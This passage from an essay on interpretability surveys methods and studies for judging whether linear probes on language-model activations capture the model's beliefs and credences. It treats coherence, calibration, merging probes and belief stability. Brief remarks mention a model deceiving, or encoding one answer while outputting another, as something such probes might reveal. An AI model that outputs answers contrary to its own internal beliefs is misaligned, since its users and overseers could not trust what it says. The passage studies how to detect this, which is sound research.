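Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a representation is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The more fully a representation meets each one, the more useful it is to call it a belief. The standards apply to a representation together with the method of decoding it, so researchers could use them to compare two probes that disagree.

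Accuracy means the probe should be right about statements the model had every opportunity to learn, because beliefs should help explain why the model performs well, and true beliefs do this better than false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a stranger's language, where one starts by assuming the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. This is the best answer to the complaint that calibration only measures agreement with human labels, since the labels and the model's beliefs should nearly always agree on easy questions.

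A capable model should be almost certain about easy questions, so testing a probe on them doesn't reveal what the model's activations look like when its credence is 0.6. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest also testing statements that the model could not reasonably be sure about, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way". A probe that gave this a probability of 0.999 would clearly not be measuring a reasonable credence. Accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe measures credence, because other properties can coincide with truth in the test data.

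Coherence requires a probe's probabilities to approximately obey the laws of probability and to stay the same when a statement is reworded without changing its meaning. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same probability. The probe must also work on combinations of statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. But coherence isn't enough either, since commonly held beliefs can also be coherent.

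Uniformity means that the same decoding method should work across subjects. Otherwise we could learn nothing about the model's beliefs on medicine from a probe trained on cities. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this is a practical requirement. A model might track the truth differently for each subject, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

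The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. The intervention experiments offer some evidence of this, particularly for mass-mean probes. A thorough test is difficult because what a model does with a belief also depends on its task. For example, a model needs accurate beliefs both to answer honestly and to deceive successfully, but it gives opposite outputs in the two cases.

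If no representation meets these standards well enough, Herrmann and Levinstein think it would not be very helpful to attribute beliefs to the model. The question of whether its real credence is 0.6 or 0.95 would then have no useful answer. Even when a model does well on the standards, they don't guarantee a unique answer, because two probes could meet them about equally well and still give different probabilities.

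The results so far are mixed. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the four standards to linear probes on the main activations and on single attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Training on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, even with calibrated probes. Coherence matters most for reading the outputs as credences, because numbers that break the laws of probability can't be consistent credences.

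### Requiring several probes to cohere

One possible remedy is to train probes to be coherent. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, define the incoherence of a set of probabilities as its distance from the nearest set that obeys the laws of probability. The consistency loss in CCS is a special case of this measure. If a probe gives the halves of a contrast pair 0.9 and 0.2, the nearest coherent pair is 0.85 and 0.15. Twice the sum of the squared changes is 2 × (0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.01, which equals the consistency loss. The averaged prediction in CCS is also 0.85.

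Hess and Levine propose extending this to several probes, each reading a different layer, and to several wordings of each statement. They would also include related statements, so that the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to that of "rainy". Training would minimise the total incoherence plus a term that discourages indecision.

Adding related statements could help with the problem of scale. A statement and its negation aren't enough to tell whether the weights are too long, because if their scores are 1 and −1, their probabilities sum to one both before and after the weights are doubled. But if a probe gives three mutually exclusive options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, doubling its scores changes these to 0.50, 0.16 and 0.06, which sum to only 0.71. Coherence doesn't rule out extreme probabilities, though, since giving one option 1 and the others 0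 is also coherent, and the term that discourages indecision would push training towards that result.

Hess and Levine also hypothesise that a model's beliefs, when it has any, arise from a bundle of internal heuristics, and that each probe represents one of them. If the probes' probabilities are nearly coherent, we might say that the model has a belief, which can be an uncertain one, as when all the probes give a coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. If the probabilities are very incoherent, the model may have no belief on the matter, or the probes may have missed the right heuristics. The measure of incoherence can't distinguish these explanations.

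Agreement among probes is weaker evidence of what the model believes when researchers have trained the probes to agree. They would need to test whether the probes still agree on new statements. Even if they do, all the probes might be tracking the same wrong feature, such as a coherent account of what a particular person believes.

When the probes still disagree, a researcher who wants a single number has to choose how to merge them. Hess and Levine show that two closely related measures of distance lead to different rules, one that averages the probabilities and one that takes the geometric mean of the odds. For the statement to which calibrated MM and LR assign 0.39 and 0.99, the first rule gives 0.69 and the second gives about 0.9. In this example, neither rule improves on LR alone, because the LR score already uses all the relevant information in the activation.

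### Combining sources that make different mistakes

Merging two sources is more useful when each has information the other lacks. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the probe was unsure on many questions where the model gave the right answer a high probability, and the reverse was true on many others. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the direct answer confidently wrong were common on only one of the three datasets. Such cases might suggest that a model encodes one answer and outputs another.

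Liu and colleagues then took a weighted average of the two probabilities, using 500 labelled examples from each dataset to choose the weights. The average was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six cases. The largest gain was on science questions with GPT-J, where direct answers were 84.1 per cent accurate, the probe 88.6 per cent and the combination 90.5 per cent. On the other two datasets, the gains were at most 0.3 percentage points. They used only one prompt template per experiment and expected that better prompts could change the pattern considerably.

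Combining linear probes helps less when they read the same activation. A weighted sum of their scores is the score of another linear probe, so Roger expected LR to have already found the best combination. A commenter replied that averaging several probes often improves results on new data because their random errors partly cancel.

Higher accuracy doesn't show that the combined number is closer to the model's credence, because Liu and colleagues chose the weights to predict the correct answers. If a model's output depends on one source of information but not another, a combination of the two may predict what is true better than anything the model itself uses.

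### Checking whether a conclusion survives a change of probe

Researchers can also leave the disagreement unresolved and check whether their conclusions depend on the choice of probe. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) did this in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, a study of how stable a belief is given the model's other beliefs, which covered 12 models. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but if it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile.

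A calibrated probe first classified statements as true, false or neither. For each statement P that it classified as true, the model was given sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x was any other statement that the probe hadn't classified as false. The stability of P is the share of these sentences in which P's probability stayed above the lowest probability of any statement that the probe had first classified as true.

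Their main probe was sAwMIL, which reads every token. They repeated the analysis with MM, adapted to three categories, and with a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes by the widest possible gap. The correlations in the table measure whether the same statements were unusually stable in different models, after allowing for each statement's probability.

| Result | sAwMIL | SVM | MM |
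|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between models, cities | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Correlation between models, medicine | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Correlation between models, word definitions | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Beliefs about cities are the most stable | yes, in 11 of 12 models | similar pattern | much weaker pattern |
| Distance from coherent probabilities | small | similar | larger |
| Less stable beliefs shift more when a user disagrees | in 30 of 36 comparisons | mostly | smaller and less consistent effects |

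With all three probes (sAwMIL, SVM and MM), a statement's own probability didn't fully determine its stability. The other conclusions held up well with the SVM but less well with MM. Even with sAwMIL, the evidence about disagreeing users was imprecise, since the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 comparisons.

Dies and colleagues argue that MM is poorly suited to the task because it wasn't designed to produce calibrated probabilities for three categories. That is reasonable, but discounting MM makes the check less demanding, because the remaining alternative, the SVM, is more similar to sAwMIL. Both look for a wide gap between classes, so their agreement is less surprising than agreement between MM and sAwMIL would have been. The probes also differed in layer, not just training method, because the researchers chose the best layer for each probe separately. For cities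 in Llama-3.1-70B, the SVM read layer 76 and MM read layer 36. The researchers did not test CCS.

Dies and colleagues decline to treat their calibrated probabilities as a "uniquely defined latent credence". In every model and subject they tested, at most 0.21 per cent of statement pairs had exactly coherent probabilities. But the typical adjustment needed to make the probabilities coherent was only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the subject.

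The rankings of beliefs were more robust than the scores. When the researchers estimated the conditional probabilities by a second method, based on sentences of the form "x and P", most stability scores moved close to 1. Even reversing the order to "P and x" changed the estimates. But the two methods still ranked beliefs similarly, with median correlations between 0.71 and 0.81. If several probes also produce similar rankings, researchers have some basis for saying that a model's support for one statement is firmer than its support for another, but much less basis for putting a number on either.
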